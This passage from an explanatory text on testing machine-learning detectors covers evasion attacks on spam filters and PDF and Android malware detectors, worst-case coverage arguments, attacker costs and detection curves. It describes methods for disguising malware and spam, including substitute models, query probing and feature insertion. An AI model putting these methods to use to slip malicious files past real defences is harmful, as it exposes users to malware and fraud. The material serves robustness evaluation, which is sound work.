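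Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, which count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords got nearly all malicious files past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much more robust, partly because the search stopped after a few steps for most of the malicious files. The networks' scores hardly changed over large regions, so the gradient there was close to zero. The researchers then added a term that draws the search towards known legitimate files, and the modified attack got past the same networks considerably more often.

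Gradient descent doesn't work directly on decision trees. A decision tree runs a sample through a series of tests, such as whether a feature is below a cut-off of 5, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble's score is the sum of the numbers from many trees. The score stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that merely deciding whether any input gets a positive score from a tree ensemble is NP-complete. There is therefore no efficient method for all tree ensembles unless P = NP. But the ensembles that people actually train may be easier, and Kantchelian and colleagues give an exact method that had acceptable running times on common models. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard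 kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

- One set of variables records the answer to each question in the trees, and another records which leaf each tree reaches.
- The constraints keep the answers consistent, so that a feature below 3 is also below 5, and make each leaf match the answers that lead to it.
- A further constraint requires the total score to fall on the other side of the threshold.
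- The quantity to minimise is the distance from the original sample.

A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest alteration that works, or proves that none exists. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that this can take up to an hour for one sample. At that rate, disguising 1,000 malicious samples one after another would take about six weeks. Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a much faster method that improves the sample step by step, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest alteration.

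Exact searches often run with a time limit. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) lists three possible results for each sample: an altered version that fools the detector, a proof that none exists within the limit on changes, or a timeout. The tester has to decide how to count the timeouts. Counting them as detections favors the detector, and so does counting a sample as detected when a gradient search gets stuck. A successful search shows that the evasion distance is at most the number of changes it used, but a search that times out or gets stuck proves nothing about that distance. An imperfect search can therefore make the detection rate look too high but never too low, provided that it makes only changes the attacker could make.

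### Attackers who don't know the detector

So far the attacker has had perfect knowledge of the detector. In a limited-knowledge attack, the attacker doesn't know the trained detector but can collect similar data and train a substitute. To simulate this, the tester uses the substitute to disguise the malicious samples, then counts how many get past the real detector.

The attacker wastes some changes when the substitute is wrong. Suppose a spammer's substitute wrongly ranks the useful changes to message 1 in this order: obscure "click", insert "invoice", obscure "free", obscure "winner". The real filter's score falls from 4 to 3, 2, 0 and then −1.5. A score of 0 still counts as spam, so the message needs four changes instead of three.

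An attacker can train a good substitute on fairly little data. In the PDF experiment, Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the real detectors. The basic gradient attack was only slightly less successful with a substitute than with perfect knowledge. This attacker had the significant advantage of being able to label the 100 files by submitting them to the real detector. But using the files' true labels gave similar results, since the detectors labelled almost all of them correctly.

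Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers with several levels of knowledge in tests on the Android malware detector Drebin. The attacker with perfect knowledge used Drebin's own weights. The attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and learning algorithm, and estimated the weights by training a substitute classifier. This attacker was still well equipped, because it had 30,000 apps to train on, as many as Drebin had.

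They also simulated a mimicry attack, in which the attacker has the same apps and knows the features but not the learning algorithm. The attacker estimates each feature's weight as the share of malware that has it minus the share of legitimate apps that have it. If a feature occurs in 10% of malware and 60% of legitimate apps, its estimated weight is −0.5, so adding it should help disguise malware. This attack was less effective than the others for a given number of changes. But after many changes the disguised malware had almost the same features as legitimate apps, so no classifier using those features could reliably separate them. Demontis and colleagues blame this on the choice of features, not on how Drebin learns its weights.

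Some attackers can learn about a filter by sending it test messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, study an attacker who has one spam message and one legitimate message and can only see whether the filter blocks what it receives. The attacker starts from the legitimate message, which passes, and makes it gradually more like the spam:

1. Undo each difference from the spam message in turn, and keep the result if the message still passes.
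2. Try replacing two of the remaining differences with a single new one, and again keep the result if it passes.
3. Repeat until neither step helps.

Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear filter with yes/no features, the result never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. They then tested an optimised version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but for most of the search the attacker could use only ordinary English words. Lowd and Meek found the minimum by taking the changes in order of weight, as in the exact solution above. In more than half the runs, the attacker came within 17% of the minimum, and the worst result was 50% above it.

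These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that affected the verdict (16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other). The successful attacks required a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list of words. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that attackers could manage with far fewer messages.

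An attacker can also use a substitute to decide which test samples to send. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, uses a substitute to train a program that chooses which parts of a malware sample to modify and when to submit the result to the real detector.

### Changes the attacker cannot make

A simulation also needs to rule out changes that would ruin the sample. Suppose the spammer in the five-message example can't obscure any words because the product wouldn't sell without them. The only useful changes left are to insert "meeting", "invoice" and "regards", which together lower the score by at most 3. Message 1 still scores 1 after all three insertions, so it can't get past the filter. Message 2 now needs three changes instead of two, and message 3 needs two instead of one. Message 4 still needs two changes, and message 5 still needs none.

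With a linear filter, an attacker who can't make certain changes skips them and considers the rest in the same order, so the problem is no harder. Demontis and colleagues do this for Drebin, which reads features from an app's code and from its manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it needs. Their attacker can add any feature but remove only those that come from the code. They also test a weaker attacker who can't remove anything.

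Adding features to an app usually doesn't break it. An extra permission doesn't interfere with what the app already does, and the attacker can put new code where it never runs, although a detector could ignore such code by analysing only the parts that the app can reach. Removing features is riskier because an app that loses a permission may stop working. The attacker can hide a web address by encrypting it, but the app then needs extra code to decrypt it, and this code may look suspicious. Because such an edit changes several features at once, ranking the features separately no longer guarantees the best disguise.

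Other file types have similar limits. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one without corrupting the file is hard, so Biggio, Corona and colleagues allow the keyword counts only to increase. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that ready-made tools can add sections to a program, but removing some of its links to outside libraries requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. According to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, an attacker can change only 17 of the 2,381 features in the Bodmas malware collection without breaking the file or affecting what it does.

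Most of these simulations are feature-space attacks, which edit the detector's input numbers without producing a working file or message. This is reasonable for the spam filter, since changing a 0 to a 1 means typing a word into the email. It is harder to justify when a feature depends on many parts of a file. Biggio, Corona and colleagues mention detectors that count short sequences of bytes, where it can be difficult to construct a file with the desired counts. A problem-space attack avoids this difficulty by editing the real object, which must still work afterwards. For Android malware, the most established method is to copy self-contained pieces of code from legitimate apps into the malicious one. *REPLICANT* notes that this only adds features, so the malware keeps its original behaviour.

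## Why is altering every malicious sample treated as the worst case?

If an attacker disguises a random share of malicious samples, the detection rate falls in proportion to that share, so it is lowest when the attacker disguises them all. This assumes that the disguises make samples harder to detect and take no time or money to create. If each alteration takes time or money, the attacker may do better by leaving some samples unaltered.

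### The detection rate falls in a straight line

Let D(0) be the detection rate on unaltered samples, and D(k) the rate when the attacker alters every malicious sample at strength k. Suppose the attacker instead alters a random share α. In the mixture model of Biggio and colleagues, a malicious sample is then an altered one with probability α, and the detector catches it with probability D(k). With probability 1 − α it is unaltered, and the detector catches it with probability D(0). The overall detection rate is therefore

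D(α, k) = (1 − α)D(0) + αD(k) = D(0) − α(D(0) − D(k))

Neither D(0) nor D(k) depends on α, so the detection rate plotted against coverage is a straight line. If alteration lowers detection, D(k) is less than D(0), so the line slopes down and the detection rate is lowest at α = 1. If alteration raises detection, the line slopes up and the attacker does best by altering nothing.

In the earlier example of the six-word filter, the five spam messages have evasion distances of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 0. The filter catches four of the five when the spammer alters nothing, so D(0) = 80%. With two changes per message it catches only message 1, so D(2) = 20%. If the spammer sends 200 copies of each message and disguises a random half of the 1,000 with two changes each, the filter catches on average 400 of the 500 undisguised copies and 100 of the 500 disguised ones, a detection rate of 50%.

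A tester who has measured the detection rate at both ends of the line can calculate it for any point in between. At 25% coverage, this filter would catch 65% of the spam. The area under the ROC curve, which Biggio and colleagues use, also changes linearly with α. This is because the attacker leaves legitimate samples alone, so the false positive rate at each threshold stays fixed while the detection rate changes linearly with α.

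The defender rarely knows the coverage α in advance. Biggio and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a classifier will face in use. D(k) is useful here because the expected detection rate can't fall below it at any smaller coverage, even if the coverage changes from week to week. Biggio and colleagues also derive full coverage from the attacker's goal, since a spammer who wants as much spam as possible to get through, and loses nothing by altering it, has no reason to leave any of it unaltered.

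This argument takes D(k) as given. To be a true minimum, D(k) must come from the best set of disguises for the whole test set, and there are far too many combinations to try. But if the attacker can alter each sample independently, as Demontis and colleagues assume, the tester can find the best disguises one sample at a time. With mᵢ again equal to 1 if sample i passes and 0 otherwise,

max (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N = (max m₁ + max m₂ + … + max m_N) / N

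The left side is the best result over all combinations of disguises, and the right side is the sum of the best results for the individual samples.

Theorists have proved more general versions. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) shows that the expected loss under attack equals the ordinary expected loss after each sample is replaced with the permitted version on which the classifier does worst. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which this also equals the largest error that any rule can cause by moving each sample no further than the limit. These results justify replacing each malicious sample with its disguised version and then counting errors in the usual way.

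### Sufficient but not necessary

An attacker can often reach the minimum detection rate without altering every malicious sample. Message 5 passes without a disguise, and message 1 can't pass with only two changes, so altering either of them doesn't lower the detection rate. A spammer who knows this can disguise only messages 2, 3 and 4. This 60% coverage gives a detection rate of 20%, the same as full coverage.

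The straight line applies only when the altered samples are chosen at random. At 50% coverage, a spammer who disguises 500 copies of messages 2, 3 and 4 reduces the detection rate to 30%. One who disguises all 400 copies of messages 1 and 5, and only 100 copies of the others, reduces it only to 70%. Neither spammer can get it below 20%, because the filter catches message 1 even with two changes.

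The same reasoning applies to any detector if the attacker finds the best disguise within the limit. Making no changes is always within the limit, so if the detector catches the best-disguised version of a sample, it also catches the original. D(k) is therefore never higher than D(0), and no choice of which samples to disguise, random or deliberate, can bring the detection rate below D(k).

A clumsy attack, however, can make a malicious sample easier to detect. Suppose a spammer wrongly thinks that "meeting" looks suspicious and obscures it in message 5. The score rises from −1 to 0.5, and the filter catches a message it would have missed otherwise. Malware writers run a similar risk when they encrypt parts of an app, because the added decryption code may look suspicious.

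Altering every malicious sample may not give the lowest detection rate, even when the alteration works well overall. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 malicious samples before alteration and 20 afterwards, and that it missed 5 of those 20 in their original form. An attacker who sends these 5 unaltered reduces the detection rate from 20% to 15%. A tester can allow for this by counting a sample as missed if either version gets past the detector. That is fair only if the attacker could find out which originals get past, for example by sending test messages.

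An attacker may still want to disguise samples that the detector already misses, in case the defender lowers the threshold. Making every malicious sample's score as low as possible gives the attacker the best result at every threshold, so one disguised test set shows the worst case at every point on the ROC curve.

### Worst case in what respect?

Researchers apply "worst case" to the share of samples altered, the choice of disguise, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's aims. A test can assume the worst in one of these respects but not the others. The next table shows how much the example filter's detection rate varies even though the spammer disguises every message in each row.

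| How the spammer disguises every message | Messages still caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best two changes for each message | 1 | 20% |
| Best three changes for each message | None | 0% |
| Best two changes, but insertions only | 1 and 2 | 40% |
| Obscure "free" and insert "meeting" in all of them | 1 and 4 | 40% |
| Two changes, chosen with a faulty substitute filter | 1, 2 and 4 | 60% |

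The spammer in the last row uses the faulty substitute from the earlier example, which ranks "click" and "invoice" first. The filter catches three times as many messages as when the spammer knows the filter's real weights.

Demontis and colleagues call perfect knowledge the worst-case setting. They think attackers are unlikely to learn a classifier's trained weights, but they use this setting as a reference point for judging weaker attacks. *Wild Patterns* describes tests with perfect knowledge as giving "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance. These bounds hold for a linear filter but not strictly for a neural network, where even an attacker with perfect knowledge may miss the best disguise.

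Some attackers could do more damage than the full-coverage test shows, even if the simulated attack is perfect. The test usually sets the same limit on changes for every sample, but an attacker may have a total number of changes to divide among samples. Suppose the spammer can make five changes in all. Making one change to each message leaves messages 1, 2 and 4 in the spam folder, a detection rate of 60%. Making two changes each to messages 2 and 4 and one to message 3 leaves only message 1 there, a detection rate of 20%, even though the spammer has altered fewer messages. With eight changes, the spammer could get all five messages through.

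Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, study attackers who can alter some inputs more than others. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the error under a limit on each sample is never greater than the error under the same limit on the average. This follows because an attacker who is limited only on average can still keep every sample within that limit. A test that alters every malicious sample under the same limit may therefore underestimate the error such an attacker can cause.

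*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes a way to simulate an attack budget shared across samples. The tester runs one or more standard attacks on each sample and lists the altered versions they find, along with the original. The tester then divides each sample's weight among its listed versions to cause the largest expected loss within the overall budget. The best attack can leave some samples unchanged because using the budget on others does more damage.

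The standard test also keeps the mix of malicious samples fixed, so it assumes that the spammer in the example keeps sending message 1. If the spammer instead drops message 1 and sends more copies of the others, the detection rate at two changes falls from 20% to zero. Barreno and colleagues describe an indiscriminate spammer who modifies several campaigns and looks for any version that passes. They add that such a spammer must avoid sending so many trial messages that they attract attention.

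The attacker's goal can also matter. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) show that standard adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered inputs, amounts to preparing for the worst of all possible attacker preferences, which they consider needlessly conservative. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 79.8% of unaltered images, compared with 93.1% for an ordinarily trained one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.5% against an attacker who wanted any wrong label, but averaged 69.9% against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label for each class.

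A two-class detector has only one wrong label for a malicious sample, so this gap doesn't arise. But the attacker may still care more about some samples than others. Barreno and colleagues warn of a similar trade-off for security classifiers, where changes that protect against worst-case attacks generally make a classifier less effective on average.

### When alteration costs something

Dalvi and colleagues model an attacker who weighs the cost of a disguise against the gain. Let ΔU be what the attacker gains when a message gets through that the filter would have blocked, and W the cost of the cheapest disguise that works. The best strategy is then:

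- if the original passes, send it unaltered
- if the filter blocks the original and W is less than ΔU, use the cheapest disguise
- if the filter blocks the original and W is at least ΔU, send it unaltered and accept the loss

In the spam experiments, this rule sets the limits at 20 words and 200 characters, because the gain is 20 and the cost is 1 per word or 0.1 per character.

They also found a quick way to identify messages that aren't worth disguising. Suppose a message scores 30 points above the threshold and no available change lowers the score by more than 1 point per unit of cost. Any successful disguise costs at least 30, which is more than the gain of 20, so the attacker can give up on this message without searching for the lowest-cost disguise.

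*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar rule to anyone, honest or not, who wants a favourable decision. In one of its examples, a school admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. Rejected applicants change their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2, and accepted applicants change nothing. Unlike the usual integrity test, this model also lets legitimate inputs change.

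The cost of altering a sample can include the value that the attack loses. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They chose costs to reflect the revenue that a spammer would lose. Deleting a link is easy, but a message meant to spread malware is useless without its link. They therefore set the cost of removing links at ten times that of adding words, after scaling both features by how much they normally vary. They describe the exact figures as rather arbitrary.

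Costs can make it rational for a spammer to disguise only some of the five messages. Suppose each message earns the spammer $25 if it gets through, and each changed word costs $10 in work and lost sales.

| Message | Changes needed | Cost of disguise | Profit if disguised | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $30 | −$5 | Leave alone |
| 2 | 2 | $20 | $5 | Disguise |
| 3 | 1 | $10 | $15 | Disguise |
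| 4 | 2 | $20 | $5 | Disguise |
| 5 | 0 | $0 | $25 | Leave alone |

By disguising messages 2, 3 and 4, the spammer gets four messages through and makes a $50 profit. Disguising message 1 as well would get all five through but reduce the profit to $45. Making two changes to every message, whether or not they help, would cost $100, equal to the revenue from the four messages that pass.

The rational spammer alters 60% of the messages, and the filter catches 20%. The full-coverage test with k = 2 gives the same detection rate, because $25 pays for two changes but not three. Whenever every sample has the same value and every change has the same cost, full coverage gives the exact detection rate for a rational attacker, provided that k is the largest number of changes worth paying for.

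If the tester chooses another k, the result may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose each changed word costs $15. Only message 3 is now worth disguising, and the filter catches 60% of the messages. The test with k = 2 still gives 20%, which is a valid lower bound but much lower than the actual rate. Suppose instead that words cost $10 again but message 1 would earn $100. The spammer pays $30 to disguise it, all five messages pass, and the detection rate is zero. The test with k = 2 still gives 20%, which is no longer a valid lower bound.

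Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, address such differences in value. One of their examples is fraud detection, where getting a $2,000 transaction past the detector may be worth far more than a $200 one. Let g(x) be the gain from sample x, c(x, x′) the cost of turning it into x′, and τ the smallest profit for which the attacker will bother. If the alteration doesn't affect the gain, the attacker uses x′ only when

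c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

Each sample therefore has its own limit, and a more valuable sample has a higher one. A full-coverage test with a single limit is a safe bound if that limit is at least the highest of these. A limit based on the average gain isn't safe, because the attacker will spend more than that on the most valuable samples. Similarly, Kireev and colleagues found that defences that treated every sample as equally important sometimes made a detector weaker against attackers who valued some samples more.

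### When the bound stays useful

Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a detector that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. A tester who is confident that changing a word costs at least $5, and that no message earns more than $25, can set k = 5 and alter every message without estimating what share of spammers will disguise theirs.

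The result is less useful for predicting losses or deciding how much to spend on a better filter. With costs of $15 per word, a company that relied on the k = 2 test would expect the filter to miss 80% of the spam when it would miss only 40%. For these purposes, the company needs at least a rough estimate of what attackers gain and pay.

A full-coverage test also avoids solving the whole game between attacker and designer. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard even if the designer knows everybody's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum, roughly a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, takes more than polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. Both results are about designing a classifier, whereas testing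 a finished linear filter with full coverage only requires sorting its weights.

The bound applies only while the detector stays the same. In an experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, added words got all 481 spam messages past the original filter. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the attacker's strategy, including which messages the attacker would leave unchanged. The new filter missed 93 of the same disguised messages.

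## How does a sweep of attack strength measure the loss of detection?

A full-coverage test at one attack strength gives one detection rate, which may not hold for a spammer who can change a few more words. To measure how quickly a detector loses detections as attacks get stronger, testers repeat the test at rising strengths and plot the detection rate against strength, which gives the detection curve. *Wild Patterns* calls it a security evaluation curve, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) later proposed the same kind of plot, called a "robustness curve".

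### The procedure

The sweep starts with a trained detector and a test set of legitimate and malicious samples. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Keep the detector fixed, so that it learns nothing from the test.
2. Choose a false positive rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold so that the detector flags that share of the unaltered legitimate samples.
3. Choose a unit of attack strength, such as the number of words changed, and a series of strengths that starts at 0.
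4. For each strength k, find the best disguise for every malicious sample that uses at most k units.
5. Measure D(k), the share of malicious samples that the detector still catches.
6. Plot D(k) against k.

The tester has to redo step 4 from the original samples at every strength, because the best disguise at one strength may not be part of the best disguise at the next. For example, the spammer who is limited by the number of characters added uses the six-letter word when the limit is six, but replaces it with two five-letter words when the limit is ten. If the filter is linear and every change counts equally toward the limit, a single pass down the ranked list is enough for every strength.

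The false positive rate stays the same throughout the sweep, because neither the threshold nor the legitimate samples change. The fingerprint and face check tested by Biggio and colleagues shows the effect. At one threshold, the system accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. It accepts 10% of impostors who present a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of those who present a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Counting impostors as the malicious class, the detection rate falls from 99.9% to 90% or 30%, while the false positive rate remains 10%. (This test has only two strengths, since each fake is either perfect or absent.)

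Two detection curves are comparable only if both detectors have the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a detector that flags everything would appear best, because it would detect 100% of malicious samples at every attack strength.

At strength 0 the attacker can't change anything, so the test set is the original one and D(0) is the ordinary detection rate. The tester can therefore check the simulation by comparing D(0) with the result of the ordinary test. If the two differ by more than random sampling of the test set would produce, the code probably has a mistake. The loss due to the attack is D(0) − D(k), not 1 − D(k), because D(0) is usually below 100%.

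### Units of strength

Biggio, Corona and colleagues recommend a unit that reflects the attacker's effort or costs. The choice depends on what the attacker alters:

- **Words changed:** the usual unit for spam, since too many changes would ruin the sales pitch
- **Features changed or added:** for example, keywords in a PDF or permissions in an Android app
- **Bytes appended:** the amount of data that a malware writer adds to the end of a program file
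- **Perturbation size:** the distance between the original and altered lists of numbers, common for images
- **Queries:** the number of test samples that the attacker sends to the detector

Perturbation size has several definitions. The ℓ₁ distance adds up the changes to all features, the ℓ₂ distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature. Suppose a linear detector has two features with weights 3 and 4, and the attacker needs to lower the score by 10. The smallest sufficient change is 2.5 in ℓ₁, all of it on the second feature. It is 2 in ℓ₂. In ℓ∞ it is about 1.4, and both features change by that amount.

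If the attacker needs to lower the score by 20, all three numbers double. Switching between these definitions therefore stretches or shrinks the detection curve horizontally without changing its shape. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves this for linear classifiers in general. With a non-linear classifier, the shape can depend on the definition. The result also requires that the attacker can change each feature by any amount, which isn't possible when a feature only records whether a word occurs.

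A perturbation size is hard to interpret without looking at some altered samples. In the robot-vision experiment in *Wild Patterns*, the alterations became barely visible at ℓ₂ sizes above about 150 to 200, and these figures depend on image size.

The number of queries measures how hard it is to find a disguise, not how much the disguise changes the sample. *REPLICANT*, for example, reports its attack's success rate and the average number of queries. A tester could fix the permitted changes and plot the detection rate against the number of queries to see how much a query limit protects the detector.

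Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use "queries" in a different sense, to mean the passes through a neural network that the tester's own computation requires. They give their simulated attacks 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. More queries improve the search for the smallest alteration, but they don't represent a more powerful attacker, because the simulated attacker already knows the whole network.

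Some sweeps increase random noise instead of the strength of a deliberate attack. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) used a tool that rewrites malware, then added increasing amounts of noise to the detector's features. An ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 99.8% with no noise to 87.0% at a noise level of 40%. A version designed to tolerate noise still caught 99.6%. A deliberate attack could lower these rates further, since random changes are unlikely to be the most damaging ones. The test used only malware, so it couldn't measure false positives.

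### From evasion distances to a curve

The five spam messages in the running example have evasion distances of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 0. The filter catches a message at strength k exactly when its evasion distance is greater than k. This gives the following detection curve:

| Strength k | Messages still caught | Messages newly missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 1 | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 60% |
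| 2 | 1 | 2 and 4 | 20% |
| 3 | None | 1 | 0% |

More generally, let dᵢ be the evasion distance of sample i and N the number of malicious samples. Then

D(k) = (number of samples with dᵢ > k) / N

Scionis and colleagues define the curve the same way for images. The curve contains the full distribution of evasion distances, because the drop from one strength to the next is the share of samples whose evasion distance equals the higher strength. In the example, the drop of 40 percentage points between strengths 1 and 2 comes from messages 2 and 4.

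The detection rates in the table add up to 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.6. The mean evasion distance is also (3 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 1.6. The two are always equal because the filter catches each message at as many strengths as its evasion distance. Message 1, for example, has a distance of 3, and the filter catches it at strengths 0, 1 and 2. It therefore adds one fifth to each of three detection rates. Summing over all messages gives

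D(0) + D(1) + D(2) + … = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

If strength can take any value, as with perturbation size, the area under the curve replaces the sum.

Given a limit on how much an attacker can alter each sample, a designer can use the curve to find the largest possible drop in performance. *Wild Patterns* describes this as an assurance that performance won't drop by more than δ if the alteration is no larger than ε. In the example, a spammer who can change only one word per message can reduce the detection rate by at most 20 percentage points.

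Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a detection rate, and they don't all calculate it in the same way. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, counts only samples that the detector caught before the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by the number of all samples. With two changes per message, three of the four messages that the filter originally caught get through, which is a success rate of 75%. Dividing by all five messages, and counting the one that passed from the start, gives 80%. To convert the first figure into a detection rate, the reader also needs D(0):

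D(k) = D(0) × (1 − success rate among samples originally caught)

Here that is 80% × 25% = 20%. The formula assumes that the attack doesn't make any originally missed sample detectable.

If the attacker always uses the best disguise, the curve can never rise as strength increases, because every disguise allowed at one strength is also allowed at any higher one. It can rise if the simulated attacker has to use the full strength allowed. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* found that larger alterations sometimes succeeded less often when the malware also had to get past a detector of unusual data.

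The curve may also level off above zero, as it does for the spammer who can insert words but not obscure them. Message 1 then never passes, and the other four have evasion distances of 3, 2, 2 and 0. The detection rate is 80% at strengths 0 and 1, 40% at strength 2, and 20% at every strength from 3 upwards. The mean evasion distance is infinite, so a tester who wants an average has to stop at some maximum strength K. The sum of the detection rates from D(0) to D(K − 1) is the mean evasion distance with every distance above K counted as K.

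### One search per strength, or one per sample

Testers have two ways of computing the curve when no exact method is available. A fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can within a given limit, so the tester runs it again at each strength. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest alteration that works, and the size of that alteration estimates the sample's evasion distance. The tester runs this attack once for each sample, then calculates D(k) at every strength by counting.

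The second approach can save a lot of computing. To draw full curves for AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks on image classifiers that works at one strength at a time, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten strengths for each classifier and joined the points with straight lines. Their own minimum-norm attacks didn't need a separate run at each strength because they gave a distance for each image.

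*Wild Patterns* recommends attacks that make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer within a fixed limit on alteration. It argues that minimally altered samples only give guarantees about an average level of alteration. This is a good objection to reporting just the average distance, but a tester who keeps the distance for every sample can draw the same curve of detection against attack strength. The recommendation makes more sense when the attacker has to use a substitute classifier, because a sample that passes the substitute easily has some margin for error against the real detector, where one that barely passes may fail.

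Because an imperfect search can only overestimate evasion distances, the measured curve lies on or above the true one. Scionis and colleagues use this to save time when comparing two classifiers, testing the established one thoroughly and the new one with few queries. If the new classifier's curve is already lower at every strength, more searching cannot raise it, so the tester can reject that classifier and stop. In one comparison, they could reject a classifier after 4,000 queries per image instead of 12,000.

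### What a single number leaves out

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number so that they can rank detectors. Consider three imaginary spam filters, each tested on the same five messages:

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion distances | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 |
| Detection rate at strength 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Detection rate at strength 2 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
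| Detection rate at strength 4 | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Strength at which detection halves | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Mean evasion distance | 3 | 3 | 3 |

**Detection at one strength** is easy to understand, and it is the right measure if the designer knows how much attackers can change. Otherwise, the choice of strength can decide the result. Filter A, for example, looks perfect at strength 2 and useless at strength 4. Cinà and colleagues make the same criticism of attack success rates reported at a single strength.

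Even so, many papers report results for only one attack strength. Of 22 papers on robustness that Risse and colleagues examined from three major machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve gave results for one strength, five for a few, and five for a wide range. A single standard strength also gives designers an incentive to make classifiers that withstand exactly that strength. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two image classifiers changed slope at about the perturbation size used in training. They suggest that the training may have moved samples just beyond that size without making the classifiers more robust in general.

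A tester can report **the strength at which detection halves** without choosing a strength in advance. It is roughly the median evasion distance of the samples that the detector originally caught. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives such results for two filters. A spammer with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer, and one who could send test messages needed only 30.

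This number doesn't show what happens to the other half of the samples. Filters A and B both reach the halfway point at strength 3, but at that strength A catches nothing while B still catches two messages out of five. The number also doesn't reflect the initial detection rate, D(0). Filter C seems five times as robust as the others, although it misses four messages before the spammer has changed a word. If the halfway point were a detection rate of 50% instead of half of D(0), C would reach it at strength 0.

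**The average over strengths** uses the whole curve, but it gives all three filters the same score. Each has a mean evasion distance of 3, so their detection rates add up to the same total. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area under the curve doesn't show whether a classifier is more robust against small alterations or large ones. A designer who expects spammers to change at most two words should prefer filter A.

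The average also depends on the range of strengths. For the filter in the running example, the average detection rate is 40% over strengths 0 to 3 but 16% over strengths 0 to 9, because the extra strengths add only zeros. Filters therefore need to be compared over the same range. Cinà and colleagues point out that the area also depends on how accurate the classifier was before the attack. Dividing by D(0) removes this effect but doesn't necessarily make the comparison fairer. It would score each filter by the average distance of the messages it originally caught, which is 3 for filters A and B and 15 for filter C.

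Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers without choosing a single attack strength. They compare each classifier with an imaginary one that has, for every sample, the largest evasion distance achieved by any classifier in the group. For the three filters, those largest distances are 3, 3, 3, 5 and 15, with a mean of 5.8. Each filter scores 3 / 5.8, or about 52%, so the three are tied. The scores also depend on which classifiers are in the group, so adding a very robust one can lower the scores of the others.

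**AUC10%** is the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0 and 10%:

AUC10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1

TP(FP) is the detection rate at the threshold that gives a false positive rate of FP. AUC10%, the area under TP(FP) for false positive rates from 0 to 10%, is 0.1 for a perfect detector and 0.005 for random guessing. Multiplying the area by ten gives the average detection rate over that range.

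AUC10% summarises detection across many thresholds at one attack strength, so a tester can plot it against strength in place of the detection rate. This is useful when the designer hasn't chosen a threshold yet, but it can hide large differences between detectors at the threshold the designer later chooses. Suppose one detector catches half of the spam at every false positive rate up to 10%, and a second catches nothing below a false positive rate of 5% and everything above it. Both have an AUC10% of 0.05, but a company that tolerates only 1% false positives would catch half of its spam with the first detector and none with the second.

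### Eight spam filters on the TREC 2007 emails

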